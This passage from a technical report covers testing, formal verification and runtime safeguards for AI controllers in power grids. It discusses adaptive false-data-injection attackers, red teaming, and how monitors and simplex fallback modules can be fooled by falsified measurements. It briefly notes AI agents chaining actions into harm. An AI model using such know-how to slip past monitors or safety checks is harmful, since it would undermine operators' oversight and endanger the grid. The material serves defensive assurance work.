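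Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program has to build up again as it runs without failures. Retraining a neural network is a drastic fix because it can change every parameter. A developer who finds one failure in 3,000 trials, retrains the model and repeats only the failed trial has shown very little about the new model.

Researchers concluded that there was no way to validate extreme reliability requirements for complex software. An operator facing such a requirement can deploy the system with limited confidence, not deploy it, or set a less demanding requirement and openly accept the risk. How reliable the software must be depends on the larger system. A grid-balancing controller may need only moderate reliability if enough reserve power and conventional protection back it up, and testing may be able to show that it meets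 that requirement.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on the paper in a newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, and found its basic message still valid. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but anyone running a billion simulated hours must also trust the simulator and the program that decides whether each output was correct. They also rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them, because what a test can show varies from system to system.

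*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### Simulated grids with an opponent

Researchers can't attack a working national grid to test its controllers, so most tests of controllers take place in simulation. In the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions, started by the French transmission operator RTE, programs operate a simulated grid and try to avoid a blackout. One track in 2020 added an automated opponent that disconnected power lines at unpredictable times. AI4REALNET, an EU-funded research project, works with simulated power grids, railways and air traffic.

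An opponent that cuts lines is an important test, but the program still receives genuine readings of the damaged grid. Testing for false data injection requires an opponent that alters the readings. It also matters whether the opponent learns. Cutting lines at random is more like accidental failures than an attack, because the opponent doesn't search for the program's weaknesses.

*ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) compares prepared attacks with an attacker that learns. It tests a defence that shuffles the identity labels on grid sensors every few seconds, and the control centre then restores the correct order. An attacker who tries to falsify one sensor often hits another instead, and the false readings no longer agree, so the residual check can catch them. A reinforcement-learning agent decides how many sensors to shuffle, which ones, and how to restore them. Haider and colleagues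 trained two versions of this agent with different learning algorithms, DQN and PPO.

In the standard evaluation, both defenders faced prepared attacks they hadn't seen in training. Haider and colleagues then trained an attacker that could observe the state of the grid and some of the defender's latest settings. It chose which sensor readings to falsify and by how much. After a first round of training, they trained the defenders against this attacker and then trained the attacker again. The table gives the average error in the restored readings at the sensors the attacker targeted.

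| Simulated grid | DQN, prepared attacks | DQN, trained attacker | PPO, prepared attacks | PPO, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 14.6% | 38.2% | 30.1% | 38.8% |
| 57 buses | 31.9% | 57.8% | 19.9% | 38.5% |
| 118 buses | 5.0% | 20.6% | 17.7% | 19.4% |

The trained attacker increased the error in every comparison, even though both defenders had trained against an earlier version of it. The paper's conclusion gives the largest increase as 2.6 times, but its results for DQN on the largest grid show an increase of about 4.1 times, with wide variation between runs. On that grid, DQN performed much better than PPO under prepared attacks but slightly worse under the trained attacker.

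The detection rate barely changed. On the largest grid, the DQN defender's system caught 93% of the falsified sensors against prepared attacks and 92% against the trained attacker. On the 57-bus grid, the share of attacks that reached their target undetected fell from 2.9% to 1.8%, while the error nearly doubled. An operator who tested only detection would have concluded that the defence was still working well.

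PPO's smaller increases are hard to interpret because Haider and colleagues trained the attacker only against the DQN defender, then used it against both. An attacker trained against PPO might have done more damage. The final test also covered just 50 simulated episodes for each defender and grid.

### Real equipment and human testers

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, real devices exchange data with a simulated grid in real time, which can reveal delays and communication faults that a pure simulation leaves out. Haider and colleagues connected one physical measuring device and 18 virtual ones to a simulated 118-bus grid and ran the trained DQN defender without retraining it. The running detection rate reached 83.2% by the end of the session, compared with about 93% in simulation. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because the running rate started at zero. The defence neutralised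 290 of 342 falsified data frames.

The hardware test also measured how long the control centre waited for usable data after each reshuffle. The delay averaged 78 milliseconds and peaked at 383, nearly 13% of the three-second cycle. Haider and colleagues don't report running the trained attacker on this equipment, so the test is better evidence about timing than about adaptive attacks.

Running in real time also limits the number of trials. A defence that acts every three seconds completes 3,000 cycles in two and a half hours. A controller that acts every 15 minutes takes a month to complete the same number, and would take three years to complete the 105,000 trials in the statistics above. It is sensible to run the long search in simulation and then repeat the most damaging cases on real equipment.

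A red team is a group of people an organisation asks to attack its own system. Nasr and colleagues recruited human testers to attack a selected set of language-model defences. Together, the testers succeeded in every scenario, while the researchers' automated search succeeded in 69%. For images, however, Nasr and colleagues say that simple search algorithms work far better than people. Meter readings are numbers, so search algorithms probably work better on them too, and testers may help most by studying the defence and writing a search for it. If a language model sorts control-room alarms, people should try to mislead it directly.

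A red team can also test the assumptions built into a search algorithm. If the threat model allows changes to three meters, the team can use a replica of the network to check whether an attacker who reached those three could also reach a fourth. It may also find an easier way in that avoids the AI model. The results depend heavily on the team's skill and the time available, so a failed attempt can't be used to estimate the system's failure rate.

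### What a good test report states

A percentage such as "99.6% robust" means little without the conditions of the test. Athalye and colleagues ask for claims specific enough for others to test, including the permitted alterations and what the attacker knows about the model, its training data and any randomness. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), Carlini and colleagues' 2019 checklist calls for adaptive attacks, a variety of attacks, and confirmation that each attack's search had stopped improving before it ended.

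For infrastructure, the report also has to describe the grid and the practical consequences of a failure. An invented report on a demand forecaster might contain the following:

| Subject | Statement in the report |
|---|---|
| Model and system | Model version, date of last training, grid topology, and checks active during the test |
| Attacker's access | Can shift two load readings by up to 0.5 GW each |
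| Attacker's knowledge | Knows the model and all plausibility checks |
| Acceptable output | Forecast error below the reserve of 1 GW |
| Attacks | Gradient search with restarts, random search, and a search designed for this model, with the computing time for each |
| Test situations | 3,000 quarter-hours drawn at random from two years of operation |
| Result | At least one attack succeeded in 12 situations (0.4%), with a 95% upper bound of 0.65% for these attacks |
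| Consequences | Largest error 1.3 GW, which exceeds the reserve by 0.3 GW |
| Reasons to repeat the test | Retraining, a new topology, or a newly published attack that fits the threat model |

The report should include attacks that failed. Tramèr and colleagues complain that papers usually present only the final, successful attack, so readers can't learn what else the researchers tried or how they found the attack that worked. With a list of failed attempts, the operator can also see which ideas a new tester needn't repeat.

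A test report should state how much computing time the attacks used, because testers can make a system look more robust by stopping the attacks early. Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to assume that an attacker will give up after a few thousand steps. Testers always have limited computing time, and stating the limit lets the operator compare it with what a plausible attacker could use.

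The full report would also be useful to attackers, since it describes 12 situations in which the forecast fails. An operator could reasonably share the full version only with the developer and an auditor, and publish a summary. The summary should state what access the attacker was assumed to have, because a model that withstands changes to two readings may fail if someone can change three.

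## What formal verification can prove

Formal verification uses a model's equations to prove that no input in a chosen set can lead to an unacceptable output. The set can contain infinitely many inputs, such as every combination of two load readings within 0.5 GW of their true values. Attacking a model in 3,000 grid situations shows only how it handles those attacks in those situations, while a proof covers any attack that keeps the inputs within the set, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Robustness proved this way is called certified robustness.

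A proof can cover infinitely many cases by using the structure they share. For example, n² + n is even for every whole number n because it equals n(n + 1), and one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. Checking numbers one by one could never establish this for all of them.

Forecasters A and B are linear, so a short formula gave the exact worst error for each. Neural networks aren't linear, but many consist of simple pieces. The most common non-linear piece is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

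### A proof by hand

Take a network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons:

y = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b)

Suppose a can be anything from 1 to 2, b anything from 0 to 1, and y must never exceed 2.5.

Interval arithmetic carries a lower and an upper bound through each step of the calculation. Here a + b lies between 1 and 3, and a − b between 0 and 2. Neither can be negative, so the ReLUs change nothing, and y is at most 3 − 0 = 3.

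This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The sum a + b reaches 3 only if a = 2 and b = 1, while a − b reaches 0 only if a = b = 1. Interval arithmetic ignores this conflict because it treats the two neurons as if they had separate inputs. Since y = (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b, its true maximum is 2.

The developer can get a tighter bound by splitting the set into smaller boxes:

| Box | a | b | Largest a + b | Smallest a − b | Bound on y |
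|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole set | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Small b | 1 to 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Large b | 1 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Large b, small a | 1 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Large b, large a | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

When the developer splits the set at b = 0.5, the half with small b needs no further splitting. The other half still has a bound of 3, so the developer splits it at a = 1.5. The three resulting boxes have bounds of 2, 2.5 and 2.5 and cover the whole set, which proves that y never exceeds 2.5.

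This procedure, called branch and bound, splits only the boxes whose bounds are too loose. It stops when every box passes or when it finds an actual input that violates the property.

Proving tighter properties requires more boxes. In this network, the bound for a box is twice its largest value of b plus the width of its range of a. Proving that y stays below 2.1 therefore means cutting the range of a into slices narrower than 0.1 wherever b is close to 1. The number of boxes grows quickly with more inputs, since halving the range of each of 20 inputs once produces about a million.

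### Better bounds and exact solutions

Linear bound propagation avoids much of this splitting by carrying formulas in a and b through the network instead of plain numbers. In the example, it finds y = 2b and gets the exact maximum without splitting.

It becomes less exact when a neuron's input can be either positive or negative. Suppose b can now go up to 2, so that a − b lies between −1 and 2, and the developer wants to prove that y is never negative. The ReLU bends at zero, so the method replaces it with a straight line that lies on or above it over the whole range. That line is ⅔(a − b + 1), which gives

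y ≥ (a + b) − ⅔(a − b + 1) = a/3 + 5b/3 − ⅔

At a = 1 and b = 0 this bound is −⅓, although y is never below 0. The developer can fix this by splitting on the neuron instead of the inputs. If a − b is at least zero, then y = 2b, which can't be negative. If a − b is negative, the second ReLU outputs zero and y = a + b, which is at least 1.

α,β-CROWN, the leading verification program, combines these ideas. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, explain that it adjusts the slopes of the bounding lines (the α) to tighten the result and uses multipliers (the β) to take account of each split on a neuron. With enough computing time, it always reaches a proof or a counterexample for a ReLU network.

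Mixed-integer programming describes the network exactly instead. It gives each ReLU a variable r that can only be 0 or 1. If the ReLU's input ẑ lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output z has to satisfy

z ≥ ẑ, z ≥ 0, z ≤ u · r, z ≤ ẑ − l · (1 − r)

Setting r = 0 forces z to be 0, and setting r = 1 forces z to equal ẑ. The whole network then becomes an optimisation problem, and a standard solver can find the largest possible y. But each neuron that can switch on or off doubles the number of possible patterns, so 150 such neurons have up to 2¹⁵⁰ patterns, or about 10⁴⁵. Solvers can rule out large groups of patterns at once, especially if interval arithmetic has first supplied tight bounds l and u.

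### Networks that classify grid states

In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) presented what they believed to be the first verification framework for neural networks in power systems. Their networks classify a grid's operating point as safe or unsafe. In the 9-bus and 162-bus examples below, an operating point is safe if power flows and generators stay within their limits even when any one line on a given list fails. In the 14-bus example, the grid must also settle after small disturbances.

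| Grid | Network | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 4 inputs, 3 layers of 50 neurons | How far every input can rise from its minimum with the answer always "safe" | 32.7% of its range |
| 14 buses | 4 inputs, 3 layers of 50 neurons | Whether changing the inputs by up to 1% can change the answer | Impossible for over 99% of test cases |
| 162 buses | 17 inputs, 4 layers of 100 neurons | How far every input can rise from zero with the answer always "unsafe" | 65.2% of its range |

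These proofs describe the networks' answers, which can still be wrong. In dense sampling of the 9-bus grid, the truly safe region extended only to about 31.7%, so the network provably classifies some unsafe states as safe. The 162-bus grid has no safe state closer to zero than 66.2%, so that network also classifies at least one unsafe state as safe. Test accuracy above 99% wouldn't have revealed where this error lies.

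A changed answer isn't always an error, because the neural network should change its answer when an alteration moves the grid across its safety limit. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis therefore used conventional software to recalculate the correct answer for each alteration the solver found. On the 162-bus grid, alterations of up to 10% could make the network wrongly change its answer in 129 of 3,000 test cases.

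Without a power-balance constraint, the highest wind output that the solver found the 9-bus networks would classify as safe was 97% to 99% of capacity. The solver reached these values by setting the other generation and the variable load to zero, which left one generator to absorb more power than it could. Adding the constraint lowered the maximum to about 90%, close to the true limit of 92.5%.

When a proof fails, the counterexamples are still useful as training data. Adding 1,152 of them to the 9-bus network's training data raised its accuracy on new cases from 97.8% to 99.5%, and the network wrongly changed its answer less often.

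### Worst cases in optimal power flow

Optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest way to run a grid's generators without breaking any operating limit. A neural network can approximate the answer much faster than conventional software, but its answer may overload a line. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) used mixed-integer programming and a linear approximation of the grid to calculate the exact worst-case violations for such networks over their whole input range. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) added a training-loss penalty for exceeding generator limits, which cut the worst violation of those limits by at least 25%.

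Giraud and colleagues went further and used the full nonlinear power flow equations, on grids of 57 to 793 buses. Their networks had three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons each, and the proofs covered all loads between 60% and 100% of nominal. Since α,β-CROWN only checks whether a violation can exceed a given value, they ran it repeatedly, halving the range of possible values each time. If a run timed out, they kept the last proven value, so their bounds may be above the true worst case but can't be below it.

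The first of the two designs compared predicts the voltage at every bus and was between about 6,800 and 60,000 times as fast as the conventional solver. The verifier can check every operating limit because it can handle the formula that relates the limits to the voltages. However, the predicted voltages don't always match the actual demand. The second design predicts only the generator settings and leaves the rest to a conventional power flow program. It meets demand exactly but was only 40 to 140 times as fast as the solver. The verifier can't carry bounds through the power flow program, so it can't prove that line flows stay within their limits. A grid operator may therefore have to choose between a design that meets demand exactly and one that is easier to verify.

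Penalising worst-case violations during training reduced the second design's worst violation of generator output limits by at least 55%. Giraud and colleagues describe their work as the first complete verification of all operating constraints for networks of this kind on large grids. By this they mean that they calculated a guaranteed upper bound on each violation, and the bound is often above zero. For generator voltages in the second design, it was as high as 10% of nominal voltage, twice the 5% margin in Chung and Zhang's voltage-control study. It fell to zero only on the 118-bus grid. An operator would still need a check on the network's outputs while it runs.

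### Aircraft collision avoidance and the latest competition

The best-known verification problem comes from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, five inputs describing the positions and movements of the two aircraft, and five possible recommendations. Researchers defined ten properties, one of which is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

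*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the original calculations took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the competition, programs had 116 seconds for each of the 186 combinations of network and property, and three programs solved them all. They proved that the network had the specified property in 139 cases and found counterexamples showing that it didn't in the other 47, about a quarter of the total.

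Thirteen programs took part. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams a year earlier. α,β-CROWN came first in 2026 and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. Its results on some of the tasks were:

| Task | Parameters per network | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
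| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Optimal power flow | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, VGG-16 network | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The VGG-16 result is impressive, but parameter counts are a poor guide to what verifiers can handle. In some of those 18 cases, the attacker could change only one pixel. Difficulty depends mostly on how many neurons could switch on or off within the perturbation set, and a small set leaves most neurons fixed.

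By contrast, no program proved any of the 45 cases for the traffic-sign networks. These are binary networks, with most weights set to +1 or −1 to save computing power in vehicles, and the largest reached 96% accuracy on German signs. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the cases, so most of the failures are real weaknesses in the networks rather than limits of the verifier. The test covered only three images per network.

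The optimal power flow task also shows that verification can find violations that simple testing misses. Its designers had chosen alterations and limits for which a simple PGD attack found no violation, but three programs found violations in six of the 69 cases. The designers acknowledge that their alterations don't exactly follow physical laws, so the violations in some of these six cases may not be possible on a real grid.

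### Mistakes by the verifier

Verifiers contain bugs. Eight of the thirteen gave at least one answer in the main track that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, and NeuralSAT, another leading program, had 94. Second-placed Vibecheck had none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Running the network on a false counterexample easily exposes the error, but a false proof is much harder to notice because there is no single input to check.

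The organisers therefore include artificial tasks with known answers. One contains counterexamples hidden so that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them. A simple program that relied on PGD found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

Many proofs treat numbers as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds them, and different hardware may round differently. The rounding hardly matters if a forecast stays 100 MW inside its limit, but it can matter if the proof leaves no margin. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require programs to output proofs that can be checked independently.

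### Training networks that are easier to verify

For any input, the true worst loss lies between two values that developers can calculate:

loss found by an attack ≤ true worst loss ≤ bound from a verifier

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst inputs an attack finds, but the true worst loss may remain much higher. Certified training instead lowers an upper bound on the true worst loss, so a low bound guarantees that the true worst loss is also low. The bound is usually computed with interval arithmetic or linear bounds because they are fast enough to recalculate at every training step. However, it may be far too pessimistic, in which case training reduces the network's accuracy to prevent failures that could never happen.

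The loss of accuracy is large for images. Kaulen used a leading method to train six networks for the 2026 competition, then tried to verify each on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. "Wide" networks have more neurons in each layer.

| Network | Largest change per colour value | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
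| CIFAR-10, wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, the certified accuracy of 35.5% is far below the 75.3% that the best RobustBench network reaches under attack, but no new attack can lower certified accuracy. Even so, a classifier that mislabels over 40% of unaltered photographs would be too inaccurate to use in a car.

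At 2/255, the wide network may be the more robust one. If every image that timed out were robust, the wide network's figure would rise to 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the ordinary network. Determining which is more robust would require more computing time.

Simpler networks are also easier to verify. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis set 80% of the weights in their 9-bus network to zero and retrained the rest. Accuracy fell from 98.3% to 97.8%, while the average time to verify the region around a sample fell from 5.5 seconds to 0.3. On the 162-bus grid, the solver had not returned a result for the full network after 50 minutes but took about 22 seconds for the reduced one. For grid models with few inputs, the faster verification seems worth the small loss of accuracy.

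### Randomised smoothing

Another approach, randomised smoothing, works without analysing the inside of the network. The developer makes many copies of the input with different random noise added to each, runs the network on them and uses the most common answer. A small alteration to the input hardly changes the overall mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority.

Suppose the noise in each value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the leading answer with a probability of at least p > ½. The majority answer then stays the same for every alteration whose overall length is below

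R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The formula is a mathematical theorem, but nobody knows p exactly, so the developer has to estimate it by sampling.

If a detector raises an alarm on all 1,000 noisy copies, the formula for test runs without a failure gives 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.9931. With noise of 1 MW, R is then about 2.5 MW. Alarms on all of 10,000 copies would raise R only to 3.2 MW.

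The guarantee is therefore probabilistic. At 99.9% confidence, up to one certificate in a thousand may be wrong because the sample was unrepresentative.

Smoothing works for networks of any size, but the certificate covers the majority vote, not the original network. Each decision requires thousands of runs of the network, which may be practical for a grid forecast every few minutes but is difficult for a car camera. Noise can also hide the small irregularities that a false-data detector looks for. The certificate holds only for alterations up to a certain size, while the most dangerous false readings in a grid are often large ones that agree with each other.

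### A controller in a loop with the grid

A proof about a single output doesn't show what happens after thousands of decisions. Let x be the deviation of the grid's frequency from 50 hertz, and suppose the controller corrects k times the measured deviation in each step:

x_next = x − k · x

With k = 2.5, the controller always pushes the frequency in the right direction, and a verifier could prove this for every input. But each correction is too large, so a deviation of 0.1 hertz becomes −0.15, then 0.225, and continues to grow.

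To prove stability, developers look for a Lyapunov function V, which measures how far the system is from normal operation. It is zero in normal operation, positive everywhere else, and falls with every step. With k = 0.5, the deviation x halves at each step, so V = x² falls to a quarter of its previous value and the frequency settles at 50 hertz.

A similar argument can cover an attacker who can falsify the measured deviation by up to 0.1 hertz in every step. With k = 0.5 and a falsification e, the next deviation is 0.5x − 0.5e. If x is within 0.1 hertz of zero, the next deviation is at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1 hertz. Because this holds for every x in the range, the frequency never leaves the range, however long the attack lasts and however the attacker varies the falsification.

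To verify a neural controller, the verifier has to analyse the network together with the equations of the system it controls. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to put such problems into a form that α,β-CROWN can solve. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) points out that training alone can't establish stability, because it uses a finite number of samples and stability has to hold everywhere in the region. Its method splits the region into boxes, checks the Lyapunov conditions in each, and adds any state that violates them to the training data for the next round.

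*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) builds the stability condition into the training of a frequency controller. It separates the network's non-linear functions from its linear part and uses only limits on how those functions can behave. This makes the problem manageable but may reject stable controllers.

So far, proofs of this kind mostly concern small systems. One competition task contained 12 safety certificates for control problems with two to six state variables, and the best programs proved six and refuted six. A controller like Chung and Zhang's would require a proof over 123 buses, with batteries whose charge depends on earlier decisions. Faster computers may not be enough to extend proofs to systems of that size. Detailleur (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification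 of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, notes that deciding stability is NP-hard in general, even if the controller has a single neuron. Stability can still be easy to decide for particular systems, but probably no method is fast for all of them.

The proof also depends on the equations used to model the grid. When a grid loses inertia, the same power correction moves its frequency further. If inertia fell to a fifth of its assumed value, k would rise from 0.5 to 2.5, and the controller proved stable at 0.5 would become unstable. Similarly, the result for the drone task applies to a small neural network that approximates the drone's real dynamics.

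### Proving the right thing

Some important properties can't be proved because nobody can write them as formulas. An operator would like to know that a demand forecast is never wrong by more than 1 GW, but no equation gives tomorrow's demand from today's readings. A verifier can prove that shifting the readings by up to 0.5 GW changes the forecast by at most 0.8 GW. That bound doesn't include the forecast's ordinary error, which operators can estimate only from past data.

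Cameras have the same problem, since no formula defines every image of a stop sign. Developers can prove robustness around particular photographs, but a car's camera will capture other images. Verification is more powerful for ACAS Xu and optimal power flow, where researchers can state the property for the whole range of inputs.

A proof can also cover the wrong perturbation set. In the toy grid with two meters, for example, the size limit left out the most damaging readings. Standards such as ISO/IEC 24029-2, which covers formal methods for neural-network robustness, can't specify the right set for a particular grid. The developer could instead try to prove the property for all readings that pass the residual check, but that set may be so large that the property is false or the verifier runs out of time.

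Finally, each proof applies to one set of parameters. If an operator retrains a forecasting model every month, the developer has to repeat the proof each time, and the new network may fail verification or take longer to verify. Repeating the proof would take seconds or minutes for the 9-bus network, but for a large perception model it may be impossible to finish before the next update.

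## Safeguards outside the model

Attack tests can miss weaknesses, and robustness often can't be proved for large or frequently retrained models. An operator can instead design the surrounding system so that a wrong output does little harm. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that no evidence gathered before deployment can guarantee that a learned system will behave only in ways its designers anticipated, and that this evidence should be supplemented with safety limits enforced during operation. A stronger view is that with good enough limits, the model's robustness affects only the system's performance, not its safety.

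A controller might decide how much solar power to let into a local grid. More solar power raises the voltage, which has to stay below 105% of its nominal value. The operator could place safeguards before, after or alongside the controller, and an attacker could get around some more easily than others.

### Checks on the measurements

The simplest safeguard rejects measurements that can't be right. A voltage of zero on a live line suggests a broken sensor, as does a reading that hasn't changed for hours. A residual check, which compares each measurement with the value estimated from all the measurements together, catches many subtler faults, but it misses false data injection when the false readings are consistent with each other.

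False readings can be harder to detect on local grids because these grids have few meters. Operators fill the gaps with load forecasts, which may be too imprecise to contradict a false reading. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) simulated a local grid with 26 solar installations and load forecasts that were typically off by 30%. If an attacker changed the reported output of a typical installation, only about 1% of the change showed up in that reading's residual, the difference between the reported and estimated values. The rest shifted the estimated grid state. These readings are also fairly exposed, since many reach the operator through manufacturers' cloud platforms. Xia cites a 2025 study that disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in the inverters and platforms of three major manufacturers.

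A stricter threshold would catch more false readings but also reject more genuine ones, probably most often during storms and line failures, when the operator needs them most.

### Limits on commands

An output limit applies whatever caused the command, so it also works against attacks nobody foresaw. For example, the operator might allow the solar controller to change total feed-in by at most 10% per minute. A malfunctioning controller then couldn't switch everything on at once, but it could still give a harmful command within the limit.

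Commands that are acceptable individually can cause harm together. Suppose the voltage is at 102% and the controller releases two groups of solar installations, each of which raises it by 2 percentage points. A check that considers each command separately predicts 104% both times and approves both, but the voltage reaches 106%. The check should therefore add up the effects of all approved commands that haven't taken effect yet. Even then, the check fails if another company controls the second group and neither company knows about the other's command.

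Harm can also build up slowly, as when a series of permitted discharges empties a battery before the evening peak. A minimum charge level would prevent this, but the operator has to anticipate the problem to set one. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that AI agents, which use language models to plan and act on their own, may chain actions in unexpected sequences and turn minor errors into major problems.

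### A verified controller that takes over

The simplex architecture pairs the learned controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. The learned controller normally runs the system while a decision module monitors the state. If the system comes too close to an unsafe state, the module switches control to the verified controller, so engineers don't have to prove anything about the learned one.

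The module has to switch early enough for the simple controller to stop the problem. Suppose the voltage limit is 105%, the learned controller can raise the voltage by at most 0.2 percentage points per second, and the takeover needs 5 seconds to take full effect. The voltage could rise by one point in that time, so the module has to switch at 104%. If the takeover needed 15 seconds, the module would have to switch at 102%. If the grid usually runs at 103% on sunny days, the learned controller would then be idle when it was most useful. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that the practical value of the architecture depends on how cautiously engineers estimate the region in which the simple controller can keep the system safe.

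In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and Smolka (2022) derived the switching rule automatically using a barrier certificate. This is a function that separates safe states from unsafe ones and proves that the simple controller never crosses the boundary. They report that a simulated microgrid with a reinforcement-learning controller stayed safe even under attacks on the neural controller, and that the module didn't switch earlier than necessary. These results are good evidence that an unreliable model can be part of a safe system.

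However, an attacker might also falsify the decision module's measurements. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, points out that the usual safety guarantees assume the module knows the true state or makes only random errors. If false readings can hide at most one percentage point of voltage, the operator can lower the switching threshold by one point, but no threshold is low enough if the readings can hide any amount.

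Al-Eryani calculated how many falsified measurements the module can tolerate, using mobile phone networks as an example. Without measurement noise, it can withstand q falsified channels only if any 2q channels could be removed and the rest would still show whether the system is safe. For a single voltage that several meters measure directly, this requires 2q + 1 meters. With three meters, the module can rely on the two correct readings to override a false one. With two meters that read 103% and 107%, it can't determine which is right. To be cautious, it could switch whenever any possible state is unsafe, but the attacker could then force a switch with one false reading.

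The number of falsified channels that can be tolerated rises considerably if the attacker can't reach some of the meters. In Al-Eryani's example network, three trusted measurements raised it from two to six, which was all of the untrusted channels. Protecting a few well-placed meters may therefore be more useful to a grid operator than adding many exposed ones.

An attacker can also create a dangerous condition that the meters measure accurately, for instance by switching on thousands of hijacked car chargers. Encryption and digital signatures don't help, because the meter readings are genuine. The simplex architecture can handle this attack if its simple controller is strong enough to correct the condition, because the decision module can detect the danger from the readings and switch to that controller.

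Attackers can also target the simple controller. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* reports that US agencies issued an advisory in August 2026 warning that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against widely used industrial controllers. The attackers' tools can read and change the controllers' programs, and a proof about a fallback program no longer applies if an attacker has replaced that program.

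### Protection relays

A protection relay measures current or voltage at one point in the grid and opens a circuit breaker if the value passes a set limit. It usually acts within a fraction of a second and works without the model or the control room. If the solar controller drove the voltage far too high, relays would disconnect equipment before it was seriously damaged.

Protective relays disconnect equipment when currents or voltages become abnormal, but disconnecting equipment can make a wider problem worse, as it did in the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. A model that pushes many parts of the grid towards their limits at once could therefore cause a blackout even if every relay worked as designed. Relays also don't respond to a shortage of reserve capacity, because currents and voltages remain normal until a power station fails and nothing is available to replace it. And many modern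 relays are digital devices on a network, so an attacker with enough access could change their settings.

### When the model and the check fail together

Suppose an attack defeats the model in 1 case in 100 and a separate check in 1 case in 100. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that both fail in 1 case in 10,000. The correct formula is

P(both fail) = P(model fails) · P(check fails, given that the model has failed)

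The second factor is 1% only if the failures are independent. It may be close to 100% if the model and the check read the same falsified meters.

| Share of the model's failures that the check misses | Both fail | Failures a year if someone attacks every 15-minute decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 in 10,000 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 35 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 175 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 350 |

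An operator can't determine which row applies by testing the model and the check separately. The tester has to run the check on the cases in which the model failed. If the attacks targeted only the model, even this underestimates how often both fail, because a real attacker would look for cases that defeat both.

In Xia's simulation, software or an AI agent asked to release solar power that the operator had held back. A check simulated the resulting voltages before deciding whether to approve the request, but it used the same estimated grid state as the requester. When the solar readings were carefully falsified, the check approved 95% of the unsafe requests, even though it also looked for bad data.

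Suppose the true voltage is 104% and the release will raise it by 1.5 points, to an unsafe 105.5%. If false data lower the estimate to 102.5%, the check predicts 104% and approves the request. Xia's alternative takes a voltage reading from a smart meter near the affected installations and adds the predicted rise to it. The meter shows 104%, so the check predicts 105.5% and rejects the request.

With four such readings per request, the alternative check approved only 3.1% of the unsafe requests. It also rejected 22% of the safe ones, and every safe request it rejected was within 1% of the voltage limit. When Xia fed the same four readings into the state estimator and set both checks to reject the same number of safe requests, the estimator-based check approved 32% of the unsafe requests, while the check that used the meters directly approved 8%. This is presumably because the many false readings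 in the estimator outweighed the few genuine ones.

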